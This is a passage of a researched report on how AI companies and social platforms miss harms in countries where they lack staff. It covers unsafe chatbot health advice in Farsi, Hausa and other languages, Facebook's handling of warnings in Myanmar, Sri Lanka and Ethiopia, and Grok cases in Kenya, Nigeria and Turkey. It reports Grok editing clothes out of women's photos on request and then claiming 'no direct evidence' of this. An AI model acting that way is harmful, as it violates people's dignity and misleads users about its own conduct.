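# How AI deployers detect harm in countries where they have no staff or expertise

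## What has to happen before a distant harm becomes known

Companies offer AI chatbots to people in almost every country, but they employ staff who know the local language and politics in only a few. In countries where a company has staff, it learns of some of the harms its chatbot causes without planning to, because employees use the product, read the papers and hear their neighbours complain. Elsewhere, it learns of a harm only if someone outside the company notices it, connects it with the chatbot and tells the company in a form that somebody there can understand.

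Suppose a chatbot advises a political refugee from Iran, in polite and fluent Farsi, to contact the embassy of the government she fled, and nobody at the company can read the reply. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports a similar case from a 2025 test, in which a Farsi answer about a political refugee recommended the embassy. Eight linguists from the organisation, which translates for refugees and asylum seekers, compared three widely used models' answers in English with their answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish. The test set, Mozilla Data Collective's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)*, has 120 prompts. One described a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor for lack of papers, and every non-English run produced a list of herbal remedies. In English, Google's Gemini sometimes declined to give the list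 and urged medical care, but it never declined in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish. No real refugee received these answers, and newer models have since replaced the three in the test. Still, an employee who tried the medical question in English could have seen the safe answer and had no reason to look further.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined the real ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. An AI model scored each conversation for safety and rated between 20.6% (Nigeria) and 26.3% (Pakistan) of each country's conversations high-risk. In one, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for an infant in contact with an active case. The scores measure risk, so it is not known how many of these users were harmed, and the study gives no breakdown by language.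 Such failures happen in private chats, "invisible to clinicians, family members, and regulators".

### Deployers, signals and delays

In the broad sense, a deployer is any organisation that makes an AI system available to users, whether or not it built the underlying model. EU law uses the word more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the AI Act, uses "provider" for whoever develops or commissions a system and markets it under their own name, and "deployer" for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, such as a hospital with a chatbot it has bought. Both are deployers in the broad sense.

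An unstaffed market is a country or language community where a company has users but no employees or contracted experts who know the language and politics. It can be close to the company's own offices. A firm with a large office in Berlin may have nobody who can read what Kurdish speakers in the same city type into its chatbot.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, separates harm that has happened from harm that could. In the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

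- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. The embassy answer, given in a test, was a hazard. It would have been an incident if a refugee had followed it and been harmed.

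Companies seldom witness an incident. Instead, they receive signals, which are any information that could show a harm is occurring. Signals come from automated monitoring of the system, users' complaints, local organisations that watch or test the product, public incident reports, and trusted flaggers, which are outside organisations whose reports a company has agreed, or is legally required, to prioritise.

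Detection lag is the time from the start of a harm to the first signal reaching the company, and response lag is the time from that signal to a decision. If a chatbot begins to recommend a wrong dose on 1 March, a nurse's complaint arrives on 20 June and the company decides what to do on 5 July, the detection lag is 111 days and the response lag is 15. The two lags need different remedies. More sources of signals shorten the detection lag, but they don't help when a complaint sits in a queue because nobody can read it. Someone has to escalate that complaint to a person with authority to act. Facebook's record in Myanmar showed that a warning can reach a company without leading to action.

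### Four filters between a harm and a public record

Most harms never enter a public record at all. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into an incident database as a funnel with six filters in sequence. Four of them explain most of what goes wrong with a distant harm: detection, attribution, recording and capture. (The other two are disclosure, where the record has to reach someone who reports it, and scope, where the report has to fit the database's definitions.)

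Suppose the infant with the tuberculosis contact later fell ill. Detection requires the harm to be visible, and a parent who trusted the advice has no reason to look for early signs. Attribution requires someone to recognise an AI failure, but the family will probably blame the infection, and a doctor would have to think of asking what the parent had read on a phone. Recording requires a record that survives, but the chat may disappear with the phone, and the clinic's notes may mention only the disease. Capture requires a database to pick up the report. The OECD's monitor works from news articles, so it misses cases that no news outlet covers.

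Each filter acts only on what got through the one before, so the share of harms on record is the product of the pass rates:

share on record = detection × attribution × recording × capture

Nobody has measured these rates. With invented rates of 50%, 30%, 40% and 20%, the share of harms that pass all four filters is 1.2%. The table shows how many of 10,000 harms would pass each filter at those rates, and how many would in a market where every rate is a quarter lower.

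| Filter | Pass rate | Harms left | Pass rate, a quarter lower | Harms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 5,000 | 37.5% | 3,750 |
| Attribution | 30% | 1,500 | 22.5% | 844 |
| Recording | 40% | 600 | 30% | 253 |
| Capture | 20% | 120 | 15% | 38 |

People in the two markets were harmed equally often, but the second has less than a third as many harms on record (0.75⁴ is about 0.32). Anyone who compared the counts would think it three times as safe. If the same disadvantage applied at all six filters, the ratio would drop to 0.18. Mengesha and colleagues, who give no pass rates, write that biases of visibility, media interest, language and geography "compound multiplicatively". Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to pursue a case, no journalist reports it, and the lender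 eventually replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern.

A company can also learn of harms from user complaints, without waiting for them to appear in the database. In the example, users notice 1,500 harms and blame the chatbot for them, compared with 120 harms that end up on record. Complaints would reveal fewer than 1,500, since many of those users will never write in.

The gap between harm and public reports of it can be very wide even in the United States, where victims write in English and the press follows AI closely. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with US users who had sought support. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that contributors build mainly from news articles, had 12 matching entries for that year. The comparison is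 rough because the 4 million are bad answers, a much broader category than injuries, and because a few of the 12 entries cover many cases at once. Together the entries could represent about 10,000 to 110,000 cases, but even the top of that range is under 3% of the estimate. The estimate also depends on a figure that only OpenAI could have produced, that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The researchers had to assume that other companies' chatbots are similar.

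### Private chats and public posts

Social media platforms have the longest record of missing harm in distant markets, but chatbots produce fewer signals of harm than platforms do. If 1,000 people see a dangerous public post and each has a 1 in 500 chance of reporting it, the platform has about an 86% chance of getting at least one report (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so at the same rate the chance of a report is 0.2%. That reader is also badly placed to judge the answer. People ask a chatbot about a child's fever because they do not know what to do, so they have no reason to complain about a wrong answer that sounds confident.

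Once a platform has identified a harmful image or text, software can look for copies, but a chatbot composes each answer afresh. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, notes that the same input can produce different outputs. A tester who gets a safe answer therefore cannot be sure that the next user will.

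The risk of a response can also depend on who is asking. One user in India asked how to tone muscles and got a routine of heavy exercises, which scored 6 out of 7 for safety when judged on its own. But the user's earlier chats had mentioned surgery on the small intestine, which made the routine a hernia risk, and with that history in view the score fell to 1. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had such histories for 5,657 conversations. Of those that looked low-risk in isolation, 25.8% turned out to be high-risk for the user.

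Facebook runs its own site, but a single AI model can reach users through many other companies' apps. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that developers do not know how people use their models unless those companies monitor use and share what they learn. Laws protecting personal data in activity logs can limit what the companies share, as can the developer's privacy promises to its business customers. As a result, a complaint about a health app in Lagos may reach the app's maker but never the developer, even though only the developer can change the model.

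AI companies have a large advantage because the operator of a chatbot often holds logs of both questions and answers, so the evidence exists even if the user never complains. Other AI models can read those logs at a scale no human team could manage. Rao and colleagues mention Anthropic's tool Clio and a usage study by OpenAI, both of which report patterns across many conversations. They note that the more privacy such tools preserve, the less detail they reveal.

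Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a small classifier to sort messages into twelve kinds of health query and a larger model to score the answers. The classifier agreed with a human on 82 of 100 messages, but on only 17 of the 25 from Nigeria. One researcher then read 128 conversations with high-risk scores and found a concrete failure in every one. This is good evidence of high precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful), but it does not measure recall (the share of truly harmful cases that the system flags).

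Some systems leave the company no log to read. Where internet access is poor, people run small models on their own machines, and presumably no operator sees what those models write. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked five such models matched medical questions in English and Hausa. They put the same questions to a frontier model, one of the most capable available, over the internet. On a scale from 2 (correct) to −1 (actively harmful), the small models' average fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while the frontier model's fell from 2.00 to 1.75. The test was small, with 128 answers, but the small models' drop was large, and they are the hardest to monitor.

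### Low-resource languages and code-mixing

Although Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, it is a low-resource language, meaning that it has little digital text or labelled data for training and testing AI systems. Most languages are in a similar position. According to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

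The shortage affects monitoring as well as the chatbot. When Respond Crisis Translation had an AI judge repeat its linguists' work, the judge found 159 disparities in tone and empathy, compared with the linguists' 241, and in several instances it reported a safety disclaimer that the answer did not contain. Human readers are better, but even fluent speakers can disagree about what counts as harm. The two Hausa speakers who graded the medical answers agreed almost perfectly on which language a model had produced (a kappa of 0.98, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on which answers were harmful (0.22). Most disagreements were over garbled or evasive replies to an emergency, which one grader counted as harm and the other did not.

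Code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in the same message, adds a further difficulty. It can occur alongside transliteration, the writing of one language in another's script. For example, "pregnancy mein kaunsi tablet safe hai?" combines Hindi and English, all in Latin letters, to ask which tablet is safe in pregnancy. A great many people ordinarily write this way. *MATRI* (2026), an account of a maternal-health chatbot in India, describes users' questions as short, underspecified and code-mixed. Such messages are easy to miss in analysis. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, the topic-grouping software could not place 5% to 9% of conversations in each country, typically because they were very short, off-topic or multilingual, and the researchers left these out of the topic analysis.

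Language barriers can also hide a failed fix. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises experiments in which researchers corrected facts inside a model in English. The corrections often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A company that fixes a dangerous answer in English may leave it in place for Tamil speakers, and if nobody at the company reads Tamil, it will record the problem as solved.

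## How social media platforms missed harm in Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia

In 2018 Facebook had about 18 million active users in Myanmar and no employees there. In 2017 the country's army had begun a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and about 700,000 of them had fled. Facebook had carried hate speech against the Rohingya for years, including posts from 2012, when a Myanmar activist first raised the problem with the company.

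A lack of local staff, which people often blame for this failure, explains only part of it, because two different problems were involved. A signal is missing if nobody tells the company about a harm, and ignored if somebody does but nobody there understands the warning or acts on it. Employees who read Burmese can find unreported harms and understand reports that their colleagues cannot. They help much less when managers have understood a warning and set it aside.

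### Growth in Myanmar, and the people who could read the posts

In 2012 only 1.1% of Myanmar's population used the internet. The government opened the telephone market to foreign companies the next year, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and mobile operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Most phones came with Facebook already installed. By 2018 the country had as many Facebook users as internet users, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that Facebook commissioned from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights.

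The number of people checking Burmese posts grew much later. Most of what outsiders know about these reviewers comes from Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), for which reporters interviewed former reviewers and read messages from Facebook employees. The last row of the table uses BSR's estimate of the number of users and Facebook's published number of reviewers.

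| Date | Active users in Myanmar | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | not known | 1 | not known |
| 2015 | 7.3 million | about 4 | 1.8 million |
| 2017 | not known | never disclosed | not known |
| June 2018 | 18 million | about 60 | 300,000 |
| November 2018 | about 20 million | 99 | 200,000 |

Germany, which has strict laws on hate speech, had about 1,200 reviewers in early 2018. Jes Petersen, the head of Phandeeyar, a technology hub in Yangon, calculated that Myanmar would need about 800 to have the same ratio of reviewers to users, roughly one for every 25,000.

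Facebook's reviewers worked through a queue of posts that users had reported, sometimes with a few seconds for each, and did not search for hate speech themselves. At first, Facebook's menus in Myanmar, including the form for reporting a post, were in English, which most people there do not speak. If a Burmese speaker managed to file a report, a contractor in Manila who knew no Burmese might review it. One of these contractors told Reuters that in such cases they would answer that they did not know the language and leave the problem to Facebook.

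### The warnings, 2012 to 2017

In November 2012, at a conference in Baku, Htaike Htaike Aung of the Myanmar ICT for Development Organisation, a local group, spoke to Facebook's director of global public policy about hate speech on the platform. A year later she repeated the warning to several of the company's policy executives in Bali. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) lists such approaches by date, including at least twelve direct warnings up to June 2017. Amnesty knows of others that it left out.

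Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker on a fellowship at Stanford University, raised the problem at Facebook's headquarters in November 2013. She met Elliott Schrage, the vice-president for communications and public policy. He referred her to two officials and to Internet.org, the company's project to extend internet access in poorer countries, but she told Reuters that he did not connect her to anyone "who could deal with the actual problem". In March 2014 six Facebook employees joined a call in which Matt Schissler, an academic in Yangon, described doctored photographs and posts that dehumanised Muslims.

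After another meeting in April, Facebook employees, activists and researchers joined a private Facebook group. The activists used it for emergencies because they had no other channel. The first serious test came in July, when a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman led to riots in the city of Mandalay, in which two men died. In the days before the riots, activists had tried to warn the company through the group but got no reply. On the third day of rioting, the government blocked Facebook. When Schissler asked a contact at the company about the block, he got an immediate reply. This account comes from a book by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, which Amnesty International quotes. A direct message may simply have been harder to overlook than a group post, but the difference in response did lasting damage to the activists' trust.

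Myanmar's government also struggled to report false news to Facebook. It asked Chris Tun, a consultant, to contact the company, but he failed at first. Facebook later agreed to accept reports by email, but Tun found that officials had to translate the Burmese posts into English before anyone at the company could deal with them.

In response to the riots, Facebook had its rules translated into Burmese and launched that version in September 2015. It also released stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post under hateful content. According to Amnesty International, the stickers may have had the unintended effect of spreading the posts they appeared under.

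The warnings became more explicit. Schissler gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters in March 2015, and at lunch afterwards an employee asked him whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar. He said it could. In May, David Madden, Phandeeyar's founder, told about a dozen employees in the room and others on video that Facebook risked playing the role radio stations had played in the Rwandan genocide. He repeated the comparison in January 2017, when he and a colleague, Victoire Rio, told the company that its procedures for finding and removing dangerous posts did not work. That June, two months before the army's campaign began, Rio asked a visiting delegation for a better way to escalate urgent cases.

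Mia Garlick, who had attended Madden's 2015 talk and later became director of policy for Asia Pacific, told Reuters in 2018 that "we were too slow to respond to the concerns raised by civil society". She thereby conceded that the company had heard the concerns.

### Burmese text and the software

Facebook's software could not make up for the missing reviewers, partly because of how computers in Myanmar stored text. Computers store each character as a number, and Unicode is the international standard for which number represents which character. Most people in Myanmar used another system, Zawgyi, which assigns some of those numbers to different characters. The same Burmese word can therefore be stored as two different strings of numbers, and a classifier that has learned to recognise a slur in Unicode will miss it in Zawgyi unless another program converts the text first.

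Facebook acknowledged in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), its published response to BSR, that the lack of a single standard made automatic detection harder and made it harder for users to report posts. In August 2018 the company disclosed in *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018) that users seldom reported harmful Burmese posts. As Global Voices noted, it attributed this to its reporting tools, problems displaying fonts and users' unfamiliarity with its rules. Facebook therefore had few signals from either users or software.

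Machine translation could make harm harder to spot. Reuters found a Burmese post that urged readers to kill every "kalar" (a slur for Muslims) in the country. Facebook's translation tool rendered it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company said that it used a separate system to detect hate speech, but anyone who couldn't read Burmese and clicked "translate" would have seen a harmless remark. Facebook withdrew the feature after the investigation (The Star, *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report*, 2018).

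In the last quarter of 2017, just after most of the Rohingya had fled, Facebook itself found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar. Users and outside groups reported the rest. Facebook's share rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and to 63% in the third, when it acted on about 64,000 items.

The improvement was real, but the percentage does not measure how much hate speech the company missed. Two quantities are easy to confuse:

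share found by the company = items it found first ÷ items it acted on

share acted on = items it acted on ÷ all hateful items on the platform

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2020 that the company found about 94% of the hate speech it took down worldwide. In an internal document of 2019, an employee had estimated that it acted on about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures would be correct for a platform that had 100,000 hateful posts and acted on 2,000 of them, of which its software found 1,880. The 2% figure is much closer to recall, the share of all hateful posts that are detected, and Facebook has published no such figure for Myanmar. The 94% figure can rise because users have given up reporting, even if the software finds no more posts.

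### "Your system, in this case, was us"

In early September 2017, during the army's campaign, two chain messages spread through Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service. One, sent to Buddhists, said Muslims were planning an attack on 11 September, and the other, sent to Muslims, said Buddhists were planning one that day. Mobs attacked Muslim homes, shopfronts and a mosque in two towns, according to press reports cited by Amnesty International.

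Messenger had no button in Myanmar for reporting a message, and Facebook's software did not detect that thousands of people were receiving the same text from strangers. Local activists noticed the messages and emailed Facebook on 9 September, three days after the messages began circulating. The delay would have been longer if the activists had not known senior employees personally. Zuckerberg heard of the messages more than four days after the first ones were sent.

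In a spring 2018 interview with the news site Vox, Zuckerberg gave this case as an example of Facebook's systems detecting a threat. Six Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) replied in an open letter, "We believe your system, in this case, was us". They wrote that they had needed a confident English speaker with the right contacts because they knew of no Burmese-speaking employee to approach. They added that the company had never told them what it had done about the case and had not replied to many of the suggestions they made in a briefing the previous December.

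Zuckerberg emailed the groups to apologise for not having made their role clear. He wrote that Facebook had added dozens more Burmese-language reviewers and was introducing an easier way to report conversations in Messenger. The groups replied that he was listing what the company put in, while they cared about results. They asked how many reports Facebook received from Myanmar, what proportion led to a removal, how long an answer took on average and how many reports waited more than 48 hours. The New York Times printed the email in *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here's His Apology*, and also printed the groups' questions. The figures they requested would have let outsiders measure for the first time how long Facebook took to respond to reports from Myanmar.

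### The UN mission and the BSR assessment

The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported one post to Facebook four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke no rule. The post accused a human rights defender of helping the mission and called him a "national traitor". Users shared it more than 1,000 times, and many commented that someone should kill him. The mission also emailed an official Facebook address and got no reply. The post came down several weeks later, only because the mission found a personal contact at the company. Months afterwards, at least 16 copies were still online. The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018) quotes the mission's account in full.

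In August 2018 the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar told the Human Rights Council that senior military officers should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective", though better in recent months. It also regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar. Within hours Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages, which had almost 12 million followers, according to The Jakarta Post (2018). The people it banned included the army's commander-in-chief, and it did not need staff who read Burmese to know who he was or what his troops were accused of.

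BSR carried out its assessment between May and September 2018, interviewing Facebook employees and about 60 people in Myanmar. It agreed with the activists that enforcing the rules required Burmese staff who understood the country's politics, religions and ethnic conflicts. Local groups were glad to advise but did not want to do Facebook's work. One interviewee said it felt "as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us".

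Most of the people BSR consulted wanted those staff to live in Myanmar. Others feared that the government could threaten employees or seize equipment to get posts removed or obtain users' data. BSR doubted that Facebook could have banned the army's leaders if it had had employees inside the country. It also saw advantages in placing some of the Myanmar specialists near decision-makers at headquarters.

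A local presence does not guarantee good judgement. Facebook had hired a communications firm in Myanmar for work unrelated to reviewing posts. In November 2016 the firm's managing director, an American, wrote on Facebook that the Rohingya were not facing ethnic cleansing. He later removed the post and told Reuters he regretted it, and Facebook said the post did not reflect its view. If Facebook had relied on him as its local expert, he would have told the company there was little to worry about.

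By November 2018 Facebook had 99 reviewers and a team of engineers and policy staff devoted to Myanmar, but it still missed some hate speech. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in Burmese, each containing hate speech that the UN mission had already published as an example. Facebook accepted all eight, though Global Witness did not run them. More recently, Human Rights Myanmar monitored hate posts for a year and found that Facebook deleted about half.

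### Sri Lanka, 2018

In early March 2018 mobs attacked Muslims and their property around Kandy, in central Sri Lanka, after weeks of rumours and threats in Sinhala, the majority language. Researchers at the Centre for Policy Alternatives in Colombo had been publishing studies of hate speech on Facebook since 2014, so the company had had years to learn of the problem. During the violence the researchers used Facebook's ordinary reporting tool to flag posts that called for killing Muslims. By their account, Facebook replied to nearly every report that the post did not break its rules.

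Sri Lanka's government ordered a block on Facebook to stem the violence, as officials in Mandalay had done four years earlier. Facebook later commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy Article One and published it in May 2020. The assessment found that hate speech and rumours on the platform may have led to violence, and Facebook apologised.

### Ethiopia, 2020 to 2022

War broke out between Ethiopia's federal government and forces from the northern region of Tigray in November 2020. By then, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) could draw on lessons from Myanmar and had placed Ethiopia among the countries it considered most at risk of violence.

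Meta's most detailed defence of its work in Ethiopia was *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, by two of its directors, Ndegwa and Smith, in November 2021. They stressed that Meta had invested for more than two years in a country where fewer than 10% of people used Facebook. They said its reviewers could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, and its software could find hate speech in Amharic and Oromo before anyone reported it. More than 50 local partners and independent experts had advised Meta on which false claims could lead to violence. Between May and October 2021, it acted on more than 92,000 items of hate speech on Facebook and Instagram in Ethiopia, and found about 98% of them itself.

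That 98% is again a share of what Meta acted on. By Ndegwa and Smith's own account, Meta had no such software for Tigrinya, the language of Tigray, or for Somali. In those languages it depended on reports. If users reported little, the hate speech they didn't report would not have changed the percentage.

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at the university in Bahir Dar, a city in the Amhara region. In October 2021 Facebook users posted his name, his photograph and where he worked and lived, and accused him of supporting the Tigrayan forces. His son, Abrham Meareg, reported posts to Facebook. On 3 November gunmen shot the professor dead outside his home. According to the son, Facebook removed one of the posts only after the killing, and another was still online in December 2022.

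Amharic, the main language of Bahir Dar, was one of the two languages that Meta's software covered, and the company also had Amharic-speaking reviewers. Meta had a suitable rule, at least on paper, because Ndegwa and Smith listed the removal of posts claiming that someone was a spy, a traitor or an informant among its temporary measures. The son's reports gave the company a chance to apply that rule to posts about a man in immediate danger.

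Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian researcher at Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They asked the court to make Meta change how Facebook ranks posts, add reviewers for the region and create a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims of violence incited on the platform. Meta replied that it bans hate speech and incitement, invests heavily in finding them and employs people who know Ethiopia. It also argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. The High Court rejected that argument in April 2025 and allowed the case to proceed.

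### How often was the signal missing?

Nobody has a full list of harms and reports for any of the three countries, but some episodes are documented clearly enough to classify.

| Episode | How Facebook heard | What Facebook did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of an aid worker labelled a traitor, Myanmar, 2014 | A user's report | Rejected it, then removed the post after six weeks of complaints | Ignored (misjudged) |
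| Mandalay riots, July 2014 | Activists' messages in the private group | Did not answer | Ignored (no reply) |
| Chain messages, Myanmar, September 2017 | Activists' email | Took more than four days to bring the case to Zuckerberg | Missing for three days, then slow |
| Post against a man accused of helping the UN, Myanmar | Four reports and an email | Rejected all four reports, removed the post weeks later | Ignored (misjudged) |
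| Calls to kill Muslims, Sri Lanka, March 2018 | Researchers' reports | Rejected nearly all | Ignored (misjudged) |
| Posts about Meareg Amare, Ethiopia, 2021 | His son's reports | Removed one post after the killing | Ignored (too late) |

Only one of the six cases began without a signal reaching the company. The dozen or more warnings that Amnesty International lists all reached it too. Most came in meetings and calls with the company's own policy staff, so language was hardly an obstacle.

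However, this count exaggerates the share of ignored signals, because episodes that nobody complained about seldom enter the record. In August 2018, Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found more than 1,000 hateful posts, comments and images still on Facebook, almost all in Burmese, including a post from December 2013. Facebook removed those that Reuters pointed out and agreed that they broke its rules. Users may have reported some of the 1,000 and had their reports rejected, but people rarely reported Burmese content, so Facebook had probably never heard of many of them.

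Facebook knew by 2013 that hate speech in Myanmar was a serious danger. But it often did not know about particular posts, largely because it had not acted on the general warning by hiring people to find and read them.

More Burmese speakers might not have prevented every episode in the table. In the case of the aid worker, Facebook eventually explained that it had rejected the report because the user had flagged the photo and not the comment above it. Reviewers who saw only the photo would have made the same decision whatever languages they spoke. The post about the man accused of helping the UN may have passed review for a similar reason, since the explicit calls to kill him were in the comments. People BSR interviewed asked for reviewers to see the whole thread. Facebook could have made that change in the reviewers' software without opening an office.

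Ignorance of Myanmar is also a poor explanation for some of the delays. Quartz reported that Wirathu, a monk known internationally for preaching against Muslims, kept his Facebook account until late February 2018. The cost of reviewers also explains little. Reuters reported that contract reviewers were paid $850 to $1,000 a month, so a hundred would have earned at most $1.2 million a year. Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion. Even if overheads had multiplied the wage bill several times, the company could easily have afforded in 2015 the team it had by the end of 2018.

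When the company's executives received warnings in 2013, activists in other countries were raising similar complaints, and the executives could not be sure which country would see mass killing. That excuse became weaker each year, and after people had died in Mandalay it no longer justified having a staff of four for 7.3 million users.

### The separate question of ranking

Many critics also charge that Facebook's own algorithms spread the hatred. Facebook orders the posts in a user's feed partly by how likely people are to react to them. Amnesty International argues that posts attacking the Rohingya drew strong reactions and so reached more people, and that removing posts one at a time could never have kept up. It concludes that Meta contributed to the violence. In 2018, BSR judged that Facebook was only "linked" to such harm through its users' actions, but BSR's critics object that it did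 not examine the ranking system.

Most of the evidence that Facebook amplified harmful content in Myanmar before August 2017 is indirect. Facebook employees acknowledged in internal documents that the product's design helped hate speech flourish, but most of those documents date from after 2017. Research described in a 2016 document, which covered Germany, attributed 64% of extremist group joins to Facebook's recommendations. In Myanmar, 53% of video viewing time came from clips that Facebook played automatically one after another, according to a 2020 document. After the 2021 coup, Global Witness found that Facebook was still prompting users to like pages that supported the army and incited violence.

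Facebook's payments to publishers visibly changed which websites were most popular on the platform in Myanmar. In 2016 it introduced Instant Articles there, a scheme that gave websites a share of advertising revenue based on how many people read their stories inside the app. The year before, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar had been legitimate news outlets. By 2017 there were two, and by 2018 none. Rio, who did this research, found that clickbait sites had replaced them, and many of these published stories against the Rohingya because such stories drew readers.

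Nobody knows how much of the violence resulted from any of this. The UN mission called for an independent examination of the link between Facebook posts and attacks, which BSR also considered poorly understood. The charge that Facebook's ranking system favoured hateful posts is separate from the failure to detect them. Facebook could have shown posts in chronological order and still rejected the UN mission's four reports, or answered every report within an hour while its ranking system kept favouring hateful posts that nobody reported.

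When ranking spreads a post quickly, the post does more damage before the platform responds. Reducing that spread was a job for Facebook's engineers, but the activists in Myanmar complained in their open letter that they had dealt almost entirely with the policy team. They also said Facebook had not answered their offers to work with the product, engineering and data teams.

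## AI incidents: how they came to light and which go unrecorded

Several of the best-documented AI failures outside a company's home market involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Most chatbots answer in private, but anyone on the social media platform X can mention Grok in a post and get a public reply. Journalists, regulators and other users could therefore collect its failures themselves. The table lists three Grok cases and two failures that came to light in other ways.

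| Case | Who raised it | Language | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok edits women's clothes out of photos, Kenya and Nigeria, 2025 | X users, then African and US media | English | Grok began refusing in May, but the images returned in December |
| Grok insults Turkey's president, July 2025 | A pro-government news channel | Turkish | Removed or hid about 50 posts after a court order |
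| Grok produces sexualised images on a mass scale, January 2026 | Users and regulators in many countries | Several | Restricted image editing 11 days after Malaysia's first notice |
| Software mistranslates medical terms | Researchers | Tigrinya | Not known |
| Boko Haram uses chatbots to plan attacks, reported July 2026 | An outside report | Not known | Not known |

### Kenya and Nigeria, 2025

In spring 2025, some X users in Kenya began replying to women's photos by asking Grok to remove the women's clothes. Grok refused to produce full nudity but often posted an edited photo of the woman in underwear or a bikini in the same thread. Citizen Digital's *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot* describes a woman who had asked for help editing sunglasses out of her photo. A stranger told Grok to remove her headscarf and top as well, and it complied. Other users spread screenshots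 of the exchange, and one asked whether the law offered any remedy. When somebody asked Grok about it, the chatbot replied that "no direct evidence" confirmed the accusation.

Maiberg (2025) reported the practice on 6 May in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, for the US technology site 404 Media, after a tip from a researcher at Bellingcat, a group that investigates with online evidence. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* noted that the practice seemed to have caught on first in Kenya. After Maiberg's article, Grok began to answer such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

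The requests and complaints were in English, so xAI didn't need a translator to understand them. The company may already have been working on a fix when the American article appeared, but Grok started refusing such requests only afterwards. Some older images stayed up. Dubawa's *How X users are exploiting Grok AI's prompt to undress women*, an investigation by West African fact-checkers, found one with 121,700 views on 24 May.

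In Nigeria, users filed large numbers of reports through X's complaint system against accounts that had asked Grok to undress women. X repeatedly replied that the account did not violate its rules. TechCabal's *The men undressing women with X's Grok* quotes Jessica Eni, a policy associate at the Nigerian group TechSocietal who helped report the accounts. She blamed the platforms' ignorance of Nigerian slang and memes. She was probably right about some posts, since X had closed its only African office soon after Musk bought the company in 2022. But moderators need no local knowledge to understand a request like "remove her clothes". The complaints also concerned the people making the requests, so X could have upheld every one and left Grok unchanged.

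One Nigerian user, Vivian Nnabue, posted screenshots on LinkedIn instead. An employer found the post during a background check, and one of the men nearly lost a contract and then apologised to her. Other women protected themselves by sharing less. One wrote that she would stop posting pictures before somebody used AI to remove her hijab. Companies and databases have no record of the photos that women decide not to post.

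### Turkey, July 2025

In July 2025 a temporary change to Grok's filters removed limits on politically sensitive topics. Grok then answered questions in Turkish with vulgar insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The pro-government channel A Haber reported the posts, and a court granted the Ankara prosecutor's request for restrictions early on 9 July, according to The Week's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok* (2025).

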